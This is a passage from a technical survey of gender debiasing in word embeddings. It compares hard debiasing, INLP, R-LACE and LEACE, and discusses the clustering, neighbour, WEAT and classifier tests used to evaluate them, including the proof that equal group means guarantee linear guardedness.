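| Old score and neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
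| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The baseline for these correlations is the unedited column rather than 1, because neighbours correlated imperfectly with the gender score even before the edit. Hard debiasing weakened the correlation only a little.

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, using first names to represent gender. After hard debiasing, the p-value for the association of names with career and family words rounded to 0. It was 0.00016 for mathematics and arts words, and a barely significant 0.0467 for science and arts words. With GN-GloVe, all three p-values were below 0.01. The paper reports no effect sizes, so these results indicate that associations remained but don't measure how much they had weakened.

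The result for names is the easiest to repair. Hard debiasing's original list of pairs to equalise does not include first names. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) added 5,000 paired names. In an embedding of news text, this reduced the effect size for career and family words from 1.15 to 0.59, which was no longer significant. But the clusters hardly changed. A measure of how well they matched gender was only 11% lower than in the unedited news embedding, and 1% lower in a Wikipedia embedding. This makes sense because equalising moves the names but not words such as "nurse" and "nanny".

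### Why the groups survive

In the toy example from the previous section, gender lies on the first axis, "nurse" is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "engineer" is $(-0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. Suppose we add "nanny" at $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and "mechanic" at $(-0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$. Neutralising moves "nurse" and "nanny" to $(0,1,0)$, and "engineer" and "mechanic" to $(0,0,1)$. All four words are then equally similar to "he" and "she". But anyone who knows the labels of "nurse" and "engineer" can still work out the other two, because the female words have a larger second coordinate and the male words a larger third. Neutralising also raises the similarity of "nurse" and "nanny" from 0.96 to 1.

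Real vectors behave in much the same way because gender contributes little to most similarities. If $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ that remains after deleting the gender direction $g$, then

$$w \cdot v = w_\perp \cdot v_\perp + (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g).$$

Projection deletes only the last term, which is about 0.006 for two occupations at the average absolute cosine of 0.08. Even for two strongly gendered words at 0.3 each, it is only 0.09. Gonen and Goldberg likewise note that, almost by definition, most pairs of words keep their previous similarity.

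The similarities come from shared contexts. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" lie close together because both occur with the vocabulary of cities, whether or not they occur together. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* calls this second-order similarity and uses it to explain why word2vec exaggerates some gender associations. For 68 stereotyped words, the average gender association was 0.253 in the training text and 0.450 in the embedding. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it barely changed (0.125 and 0.119). If this explanation is right, part of the gender score of "nurse" comes from contexts it shares with other words, and those contexts remain after the score is deleted.

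### Indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the term indirect bias for associations between neutral words that arise from gender. Their example of "receptionist" and "softball" came from projecting occupations onto the direction softball − football. The five occupations at the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Unlike a pitcher, a receptionist has no obvious connection to softball.

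To estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender, they compared it with the similarity that remains after projection and rescaling:

$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \dfrac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w \cdot v}.$$

$\beta$ measures how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, and is 0 if neither word has a gender component. For "softball", it was 67% with "receptionist", 35% with "waitress" and −1% with "pitcher". For "football", it was 31% with "businessman" and 2% with "footballer". After hard debiasing, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" dropped out of the top five for "softball", while "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved in. Hard debiasing therefore does remove some indirect bias.

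Neutralising removes the part of two words' similarity that comes from their components along $g$, and $\beta$ measures only that part. In the toy example, $\beta$ for "nurse" and "nanny" is $(0.96 - 1)/0.96$, or about −4%, so by this measure, none of their similarity comes from gender. After neutralising, $\beta$ is zero for every pair of edited words, wherever they lie, so it has the same weakness as DirectBias as a test of the edit.

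In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) count how many of a word's nearest neighbours have a $\beta$ above a threshold, and move the word away from those neighbours while keeping it near its original position. This changes the word's neighbourhood, which projection mostly leaves intact. But the method still treats a stereotyped neighbour as harmless if $g$ doesn't account for its closeness to the word.

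### Is projection as good as an unbiased corpus?

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves that projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, which is one defence of the method. Whether this result conflicts with the clusters depends on what "unbiased" means.

Word2vec and GloVe both approximate a large table $M$ that records how strongly each word is associated with each other word in the training text. They learn two vectors per word, the usual one and a context vector (written here with the subscript $c$), and the dot product $w \cdot x_c$ approximates the entry $M_{w,x}$. The theorem takes a list of word pairs, such as man–woman, and calls a corpus unbiased if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$ for every pair $(x,y)$ on the list and every word $w$ outside it. "Nurse" must then be as strongly associated with "man" as with "woman". The proof is short:

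$$M_{w,x} - M_{w,y} = w \cdot (x_c - y_c) = \lambda\, w \cdot (x - y).$$

Projection makes $w$ orthogonal to $x - y$, so the right-hand side becomes zero.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The vectors must reproduce the table exactly.
- Every context vector must be the same multiple $\lambda$ of its word vector.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to length 1 before projecting, because rescaled vectors no longer reproduce the table.
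- The projection must delete the whole space spanned by the pair differences, which can mean ten directions for ten pairs.

Hard debiasing as published violates the last two conditions because it rescales the vectors first and deletes only the top principal component. The exact-reproduction condition is also unrealistic for 300-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of millions. The theorem is therefore at best an approximation for real embeddings.

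Even a perfect edit would cover only the listed pairs, which the paper suggests may explain the clusters. Another, simpler reason is that the definition doesn't limit how "nurse" relates to "hospital" or "caregiver". Even in a corpus where half of all nurses were men, people would still write about nurses and nannies in similar words.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried something close to this experiment. They swapped gendered words in the training text, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appeared as "the man cleaned the kitchen", and trained new embeddings, but the clusters remained. Swapping first names as well had more effect, and in the best version the match between clusters and gender fell by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. A classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's still recovered the old labels of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. The clusters can therefore remain even if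 the theorem is true, because balancing how words occur with "man" and "woman" doesn't make their other contexts alike.

### Stereotype or ordinary meaning

Nurses and nannies both do care work, so an embedding that didn't place "nurse" and "nanny" near each other would be worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for good reasons unrelated to gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues see no reason to remove the association between "engineer" and "car". Both words are stereotypically associated with men, but their association with each other may have little to do with gender.

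Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, reject the conclusion that cosine-based measures of bias have failed, because the tests do not distinguish between two explanations for the recovered groups. The groups might be types of occupation that happen to coincide with stereotypes, or they might result from incomplete debiasing.

The words in the clustering test give the objection some support. The most male words included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm that separated sport from clothing and motherhood would do well on such a list. Some of the words, such as "mums", are gendered by meaning but were not excluded by the word lists. Other labels look like noise, such as female for "watchdogs" and male for "grinning", because they come from the unedited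 embedding and not from people's judgements. The 92.5% figure therefore measures how well the old score can be reconstructed for extreme words, which is only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

A useful control, which Gonen and Goldberg did not run, would be to delete an unrelated direction, label words by their old position along it, and see whether they still cluster. Some clustering seems likely, since deleting one direction leaves 299 others and many concepts are spread over several. If the clusters were as clear as for gender, the test would mostly reflect how embeddings organise topics.

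This objection has a limit, because a classifier can still use ordinary meaning as a stand-in for gender. In the toy example, the second axis could represent care work, which is ordinary meaning but also predicts gender perfectly. Whether such a similarity is a bias depends on what someone wants to do with the vectors, not only on the vectors themselves.

### Lowering the clustering score

Other researchers accepted the tests and tried to do better on them. Double-Hard Debias, which deletes one more principal component before hard debiasing, had the clearest success with clustering. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for the most biased male and female words, where 50% would be ideal:

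| | Unedited | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, top 500 | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| GloVe, top 1,000 | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| word2vec, top 500 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| word2vec, top 1,000 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% |

Ordinary hard debiasing already does much better here than the 92.5% in the original test, but that result is not robust. In *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021) applied hard debiasing to what appear to be the same GloVe vectors and obtained 80.5% for 500 words of each gender, against Wang and colleagues' 62.1%. The two teams selected the extreme words differently, one by dot product and the other by cosine, which may account for part of the gap.

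Results in other papers range from no effect to nearly complete success. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that two embeddings scored 99.9% or more before and after hard debiasing, while a third scored only 61% before any edit. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) clustered only the 50 most stereotyped male and female professions and reports 58.3% for hard debiasing and 57.1% for Double-Hard Debias. Random groups of so few words would score about 54 to 56%, because the measure uses whichever matching of groups to genders gives the higher score.

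The other two tests seem more stable. Ding and colleagues found that hard debiasing left a neighbour correlation of 0.688 and a classifier accuracy of 90.7%, both close to the original figures for Google News.

A low clustering score is also weak evidence that gender information has been removed. In *MDR Cluster-Debias*, Du and Joseph (2020) took the words nearest to "he" and "she", computed the first principal component of their vectors, and deleted it from the whole embedding. K-means then scored 53%, but an RBF-kernel classifier still reached 80%, and occupations' original bias scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the gender bias of their neighbours. K-means tends to split words along the direction in which they differ most, so deleting that direction lowers its score but leaves smaller differences that a trained classifier can use.

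Double-Hard Debias may have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues chose the extra component for its effect on clustering and reported no classifier test. The association of names with career and family words also remained significant, with an effect size of 1.53, compared with 1.55 for hard debiasing and 1.81 for the unedited vectors. *Null It Out* (2020) acknowledges that repeated projection, a later method that targets linear classifiers directly, does not guarantee less bias as measured by a word's neighbours.

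Du and Joseph reduced the classifier's accuracy to 51.8%, close to guessing, by first applying a nonlinear transformation to the embedding. However, the accuracy of a system that judged whether film reviews were positive fell from 80.9% to 68.5%. On coreference resolution, the method was only slightly better than hard debiasing. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 13.9 points, compared with 14.4 for hard debiasing and 20.5 for unedited vectors.

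### Which aims the replies rescue

Hard debiasing succeeds if the aim is equal closeness to "he" and "she", and nothing in *Lipstick on a Pig* contradicts that. Gonen and Goldberg call it a perfect solution for removing the gender direction. Where its conditions hold, the theorem strengthens this defence for any pairs the user lists. Failures with names are a reason to add more pairs to the list.

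If the aim is to make gender unpredictable, the replies fail. A classifier that infers gender from a word's association with care work has still inferred gender, even if that association is part of the word's ordinary meaning. The objection about labels does narrow the finding, because the classifier predicts only a word's gender score from before the edit, but the edit was meant to remove that score. Double-Hard Debias defeats one clustering algorithm, while making gender unpredictable would require defeating every classifier.

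Fair decisions are the hardest case. The argument that similarities between words reflect their ordinary meaning has some merit here, because a system may need to know that nurses and nannies do related work, and using that knowledge need not disadvantage anyone. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a different case, in which a résumé classifier learns from biased hiring data to favour men and recognises them by stereotyped words. Their experiments show that the cues such a classifier would need remain after debiasing, but they did not test whether a classifier would use them.

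*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) offers more direct evidence, from coreference resolution. Its test sentences contain no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", the system has to link "they" to the nurse. Swapping the two occupations gives a sentence that goes against the stereotype. With unedited GloVe vectors, the system was 17.4 points more accurate on the stereotyped sentences. Hard debiasing reduced that gap only to 14.3 points, although it cut the gap on sentences with "he" and "she" from 29.0 to 7.4. Nothing about nursing makes a nurse more likely to be beautiful, so the ordinary meanings of the words are a weak explanation for the remaining gap.

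The vectors show a similar pattern. Hard debiasing reduced the association between adjectives such as "beautiful" and explicitly gendered words to zero, but their association with stereotypically female occupations fell only from 0.064 to 0.047. The system also used contextual embeddings, which Dawkins left unedited, so some of the remaining accuracy gap may come from them. Weaker associations also did not reliably lead to fairer decisions. Repeated projection reduced the association with occupations to 0.017, the lowest of the methods she compared, but the accuracy gap grew to 22.4 points.

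## Repeated projection against linear classifiers

Hard debiasing removes a gender direction chosen in advance, but classifiers can still predict gender from what remains of the vectors. *Null It Out* introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) in 2020, which uses classifiers to choose the directions. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than a constant guess.

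### How a round works

The weights of a linear classifier for an attribute with two values form a vector $w$. The nullspace of $w$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $w \cdot x = 0$. Embeddings are projected onto this nullspace with the same orthogonal projection used in hard debiasing, with $w$ in place of the gender direction. Every edited vector then has a score of zero, so this classifier gives the same answer for all of them. An attribute with $k$ values usually needs a classifier with $k$ weight vectors, so each round removes up to $k$ dimensions.

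The next classifier learns from the projected vectors. If its loss is convex and its weights start at zero, its final weights are orthogonal to those of all earlier classifiers. Later deletions therefore don't put back what earlier ones removed, whereas in Schmidt's code they did.

For each round, INLP stores a matrix $R_i$, the projection onto the directions that the round's classifier used. After each round, it recomputes the projection $P$ onto the nullspace of the sum $R_1 + \dots + R_m$ and applies $P$ to the original vectors. A vector lies in this nullspace only if every $R_i$ maps it to zero, so the nullspace contains exactly the directions that none of the classifiers used. $P$ is an orthogonal projection even if the classifiers are not quite orthogonal to each other. In theory, INLP could instead multiply the projection matrices from all the rounds, but rounding errors would build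 up over dozens of multiplications.

*Null It Out* also proves that deleting a unit direction $w$ changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along $w$. If $w$ is a gender direction, for example, two words with equal components along it stay exactly as far apart as before. But this limit applies to deleting a single direction, and the changes can add up over many rounds.

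### Why one classifier is not enough

Training a linear classifier finds the direction that best predicts the attribute, but removing a different direction might make the attribute harder to predict. In 300 dimensions, many combinations of coordinates may be related to gender. A classifier needs only one good combination, and after projection removes it, the next classifier can use another.

The type of classifier adds to the problem. *Null It Out* mostly used linear support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that this gap depends only on the points at the edges of the groups. If most male words lie deep inside their group and far from most female words, removing the direction of the gap may leave most words in the two groups easy to separate.

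### Labels from "he" and "she"

INLP needs labelled examples, which word vectors lack. To create them, *Null It Out* ranked the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding by their component along he − she. It labelled the 7,500 words at one end as male, the 7,500 at the other end as female, and another 7,500 with a component near zero as neutral.

This choice guarantees that the first classifier can separate male from female words perfectly, because the labels come from a linear score. Hard debiasing deletes the he–she direction, whereas INLP also tries to delete every other direction that predicts a word's label.

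The labels don't distinguish meaning from stereotype, so "mother", "Mary" and "nurse" may all count as female. INLP projects the whole vocabulary, with no list of words to protect, so first names lose much of their gender too. Before the edit, the nearest neighbours of "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James". Afterwards, the nearest was "Pattinson", as in the actor Robert Pattinson. The nearest neighbour of "Sophia" changed from "Anna" to "Hagia". Removing gender from names is useful if names should not reveal it, but harmful if a system must recognise that "she" can refer to "Sophia".

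The labels also limit what INLP can detect. If some gender information is unrelated to the he–she score, the classifiers are not trained to pick it up.

### Results on word vectors

After 35 rounds of projection, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. But a small neural network could still tell them apart with 85% accuracy.

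*Null It Out* tested whether learning the directions helped by comparing ten rounds of INLP with deleting the differences of the ten hand-picked pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Linear accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions. The paper describes this as ten directions against ten, but if the ten rounds used the same three-class classifier as the main experiment, INLP could have deleted up to 30 dimensions, making the comparison less even.

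The experiment also repeated the tests of Gonen and Goldberg, with mixed results:

- **Clusters.** K-means no longer separated male from female words. The V-measure, which scores how well clusters match labels, fell from 100% to 0.31%.
- **WEAT.** The associations of male and female names with career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art were no longer significant. The p-values were 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761.
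- **Neighbours.** Across occupations, the correlation between the old gender score and the share of male- or female-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

The clustering and neighbour results are compatible because the tests work at different scales. Once no linear classifier can separate the genders, the two groups have nearly the same average vector, so the one large division that k-means finds probably reflects something other than gender. The neighbour test detects small groups of words, such as the care jobs around "nurse", and INLP has no step that breaks them up.

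### A game between a projection and a classifier

INLP never asks which projection would hurt classifiers most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, made that the objective. One player chooses a projection $P$ that deletes $k$ dimensions, and the other chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\;\theta \cdot P x_n\big).$$

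Here $z_n$ is the attribute of example $n$ and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. The classifier's parameters are chosen to minimize the loss, and the projection is chosen to maximize it. The user sets $k$, ideally to the smallest number that makes the classifier fail.

The game has an exact solution if the classifier is a linear regression. With the vectors in the rows of a centred matrix $X$ and the attribute in $z$, the best direction to delete is $X^{\top}z$, whose entries are proportional to each coordinate's covariance with the attribute. After this one deletion, a linear regression can't predict the attribute better than its mean. INLP would first delete the direction of the regression weights, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}z$. This direction is generally different when the coordinates are correlated with each other, and INLP then needs more rounds.

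For classification there is no such formula, so Ravfogel and colleagues developed an approximate method called R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure). The set of projections is awkward to search because an average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches over projections and all their averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. The algorithm takes a step that improves the classifier, then a step that changes the matrix to increase the classifier's loss, and then moves the matrix back into the allowed set. At the end, it rounds the matrix to a true projection.

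The projection and the classifier can keep adjusting to each other without converging, and in practice the loss did not settle smoothly. On the word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues stopped every 1,000 batches to train a classifier fully against the current projection, and they kept the projection that gave the highest loss. Anyone who uses R-LACE needs a similar check, because the last projection is not always the best one.

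On the GloVe data from *Null It Out*, with the neutral words removed, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by deleting one direction. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. On BERT vectors of short biographies, deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions, which also lowered the accuracy of predicting the person's profession by seven points.

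Ravfogel and colleagues also compared WEAT effect sizes after each method had deleted one direction:

| Names compared on | Unedited | Main direction of ten word pairs | INLP | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

The associations that remained after R-LACE were just short of significance, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.07. Their effect sizes, near 0.8, were still far from zero, even though linear classifiers could no longer tell male-leaning from female-leaning words. As with INLP, nonlinear classifiers could still tell them apart, with an accuracy above 90%.

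Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs to stop linear classifiers from detecting glasses. The projection put something like sunglasses on every face. Giving everyone glasses prevents detection as well as removing them all would, because a classifier needs a difference between the groups.

### When to stop

In principle, INLP stops when no linear classifier beats a constant guess, but applying this rule requires choosing which classifier to train, how much data to train it on, and how close to guessing is close enough. *Null It Out* used a fixed number of rounds, 35 for the word vectors and 300 for BERT vectors of biographies. It describes the number used in an experiment on tweets as somewhat arbitrary.

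Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a more explicit rule, stopping when the latest classifier's accuracy on held-out development data came within one point of what a constant guess would score. This rule also has weaknesses, because a classifier may fail for lack of data, and one kind of linear classifier may fail where another would succeed.

Accuracy can also miss information that remains in the vectors when one label dominates. Suppose 90% of all texts have label A, and a classifier can use the vectors to separate the texts into two equal halves, one with 80% label A and the other with 100%. The best guess is still A for every text, so accuracy stays at 90%. A test based on predicted probabilities would detect the difference between the halves.

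Other researchers ignore the stopping rule and compare several settings. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face-recognition embeddings, ran INLP for 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. After 20 rounds, a linear attacker's score for gender had fallen from 65.1% to 49.5%, but the study's measure of worst-case leakage was still 95.8%. Embeddings therefore still need to be tested with stronger classifiers, even after many rounds of a linear method.

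Every round deletes at least one dimension, even if it has little to do with the attribute, so stopping late removes useful information from the embeddings. As the attribute becomes harder to predict, the classifiers increasingly fit chance patterns in the training data, and the directions they find become close to random.

### Telling removal from damage

A system may perform worse after INLP because it needed the attribute or because it lost other information. This ambiguity also affects amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used to study how BERT works. They used INLP to remove a property, such as part of speech, from the model's hidden states and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A large drop suggests that the model was using the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the method assumes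 the property can be removed without removing other information.

Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as INLP does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property. The second restores the correct value of the property as extra coordinates and retrains the last layer. If accuracy does not recover, INLP must have removed something else as well.

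The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The model's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
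| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The result for the 12 parts of speech is convincing because INLP did far more harm than random deletion, and accuracy recovered fully once the model received the parts of speech back. For grammatical relations, INLP deleted nearly the whole vector, random deletion was almost as harmful, and accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. When the model could not see the word, the count of deleted directions for grammatical relations reached 820, more than the vector has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.7% with either kind of deletion. In the two rows on phrases, by contrast, a classifier could predict the property accurately before the edit, but the last layer apparently did not need it.

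Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments. For the 45 parts of speech, INLP ran for 17 rounds instead of 13 and deleted 765 directions. Accuracy fell to 14.6% after INLP and to 4.9% after random deletion, so this comparison reversed the original conclusion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds largely to chance, such as the random seed and the classifier's starting weights. They also tested two one-step methods, and with both, removing the property always did more harm than random deletion.

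Deleting random directions can also make an edit look better than it is. After INLP, the correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings on the SimLex-999 benchmark rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This puzzled INLP's developers, because a projection only deletes information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explained the result by showing that running the first few rounds of INLP and then deleting random directions produced the same improvement on SimLex-999 and the same further drop in WEAT scores. The non-significant WEAT results after 35 rounds are therefore weak evidence that the later rounds removed gender. An audit of INLP should compare it with random deletion on the tests that improve as well as on those that get worse.

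### The number of rounds is not a property of the concept

The number of rounds is not a reliable measure of how many dimensions gender occupies. *Null It Out* treats it as one when it describes the gender subspace as spanning "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". R-LACE casts doubt on this reading, since it needed to delete only one direction from the same word vectors. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the number of rounds can change even if the information in the vectors does not.

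Their construction uses two independent numbers with a standard normal distribution. $S$ determines the attribute, which is 1 if $S$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and $N$ is irrelevant. Each example has the vector

$$X_a = (S + aN,\; N).$$

Changing $a$ shears the space by adding a multiple of the second coordinate to the first. Subtracting that multiple undoes the change, so the vectors contain the same information for every $a$, and a linear classifier can predict the attribute equally well. In each round, Jin and colleagues fit a linear regression to the attribute, delete the direction of its weights, and stop when the weights are zero.

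If $a = 0$, the vector is $(S, N)$. The regression uses only the first coordinate. Deleting it leaves $N$, which contains no information about the attribute, so the count is one.

If $a = 1$, the vector is $(S+N,\,N)$. The regression now subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover $S$, so its weights are proportional to $(1,-1)$. Deleting this direction leaves the component along $(1,1)$, which is proportional to the sum of the coordinates, $S + 2N$. This sum still contains $S$, so its sign matches the attribute about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second round is necessary, and it deletes the rest of the vector, including all information about $N$.

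The second round was avoidable, because deleting the first coordinate of $(S+N,\,N)$ would have left only $N$. The same deletion works for every $a$, so one direction is always enough. INLP instead deletes the direction that best predicts the attribute, which is not the best one to delete. The theorem holds for every nonzero $a$, and also for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For a two-number attribute, the same kind of shear raises the number of deleted dimensions from two to four, which is the whole space.

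The proof assumes unlimited data and a procedure that stops only at exactly zero, whereas a practical rule may ignore a small remainder. Jin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the probe predicted an angle from 4,000 examples. Without a shear, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With $a = 1$, every run went past the first round, and the average was 5.75 rounds with a limit of eight. A weak shear of $a = 0.25$ made no difference, and with 1,000 examples only 15 of the 20 runs at $a = 1$ went past the first round. The number of rounds depends on the amount of data as well as on the coordinates.

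The choice of units for the coordinates matters for real vectors too. Jin and colleagues tested this on vectors from the video model V-JEPA 2, using a classifier that predicts whether a hand is touching an object. They measured the classifier's success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ten rounds of projection removed much less when they first rescaled the coordinates by factors that differed by up to ten times. AUROC was then 0.809, compared with 0.599 in the original coordinates.

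Standardising every coordinate before running INLP prevents this problem, unless the coordinates have also been mixed with one another. In that case, AUROC was still 0.791 after standardisation. Pure rotations made no difference because they preserve lengths and angles.

An erasure succeeds if linear classifiers fail on the edited vectors, however many rounds it took. But needing 35 rounds for gender and 20 for race would not show that gender is more widely spread through an embedding. Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the number of rounds also give the classifier's loss and regularisation, the data, the stopping rule and the measure of distance.

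The number of directions INLP removes depends on the coordinates because INLP defines orthogonality by Euclidean distance, which a shear distorts. The number stays the same if the distance measure and the classifier's penalty both change along with the coordinates. Distances based on the data's covariance change in this way. In a simulation with an attribute that needed two directions, covariance-based deletion always removed exactly two, while the Euclidean version removed all eight available dimensions in every one of the more strongly distorted spaces. Real data requires estimating the covariance, and common ways of stabilising the estimate make the result depend on the coordinates again.

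## Removing all linear information in one step

INLP trains one classifier after another because each deletion may leave some other combination of coordinates that predicts gender. A single edit can replace this search. Linear predictors can recover an attribute only if its groups have different average vectors, so making the averages equal prevents all of them from recovering it. Belrose and colleagues proved this in *LEACE* (2023) and derived the smallest edit that achieves it.

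### The definition of linear guardedness

*Null It Out* considered an attribute guarded if no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common label. But accuracy can miss information when one label is much more common than the others. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) instead uses cross-entropy, the loss minimised by logistic regression, which depends on the predicted probabilities. Belrose and colleagues extended the condition to all convex losses.

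Let $X$ be the vector of a random example and $Z$ its group, one of $k$. A linear predictor gives each group a score, $b + Wx$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how badly the scores fit the true group. The loss is convex if the average of two sets of scores never costs more than the average of their two losses. Squared error, cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. The vectors linearly guard the attribute if, for every nonnegative convex loss,

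$$\inf_{b,W}\;E[\ell(b+WX,\,Z)] \;=\; \inf_{b}\;E[\ell(b,\,Z)],$$

where "inf" is the lowest loss one can reach or approach. The right-hand side belongs to the best constant guess, which ignores the vectors.

### Why the group means decide it

The theorem states that linear guardedness holds if and only if every group has the same mean vector. Both conditions are equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with membership in each group.

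**Means and covariance.** Let $Z_i$ be 1 for members of group $i$ and 0 for everyone else. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_i) = P(Z=i)\,\big(E[X \mid Z=i] - E[X]\big).$$

Every group has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the group's mean equals the overall mean.

**Equal means imply guardedness.** Take any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss of the group's average score (Jensen's inequality):

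$$E[\ell(b+WX,\,i) \mid Z=i] \;\ge\; \ell\big(b+W\,E[X \mid Z=i],\; i\big) = \ell\big(b+W\,E[X],\; i\big).$$

The score $b+W\,E[X]$ is the same for every group, so it is a constant guess. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant guess.

**Unequal means break guardedness.** Here it is enough to find one convex loss that a linear predictor can improve, and squared error will do. Suppose $c = \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_i)$ is not zero. The best constant guess for $Z_i$ is its mean. Adding $\varepsilon\, c \cdot (X - E[X])$ to that guess changes the expected squared error by

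$$-2\varepsilon\|c\|^2 + \varepsilon^2 \operatorname{Var}(c \cdot X),$$

which is negative if $\varepsilon$ is positive and small enough. Belrose and colleagues prove this step with cross-entropy, which avoids the assumption that the variance is finite.

Suppose the eraser is $x' = Px + b$, and let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix whose columns are the covariances $\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_i)$. The edit changes this matrix to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$, so by the theorem the vectors are guarded exactly when $P$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. With two groups, both columns are multiples of the difference between the two means, so removing that one direction is enough. With $k$ groups, at most $k-1$ directions need to be removed. Rescaling or mixing the coordinates does not change this number, unlike the number of INLP rounds.

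### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate. In group A, nine out of ten examples have the value 1 and the tenth has −9. In group B, nine out of ten have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both means are zero, so the coordinate linearly guards the group. Yet the rule "A if positive, B if negative" is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression fitted to these data would do no better than a constant guess, because the loss from a few extreme errors offsets the gain from the many correct answers. Choosing the threshold that minimizes the number of errors would recover the rule.

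The same example shows a limit on what the theorem implies about fairness. Belrose and colleagues show that guardedness is also equivalent to a form of statistical parity, in which every linear score has the same average in every group. But decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold, and in the example a system that accepted all positive values would accept 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

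A second limit is that the theorem assumes exact means, but in practice these are estimated from labelled examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that guardedness then holds on the sample used to fit the eraser but not automatically on new data. With 100 examples per group and coordinates of variance 1, each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has a standard error of about 0.14. On new data, the means will still differ by roughly the estimation error, and by more if the new texts come from a different source.

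The guarantee can also fail if the network keeps training after the eraser is fitted to its vectors, because training can move the attribute into directions that the eraser does not delete. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses this by refitting the eraser every five passes through the training data.

### Mean Projection

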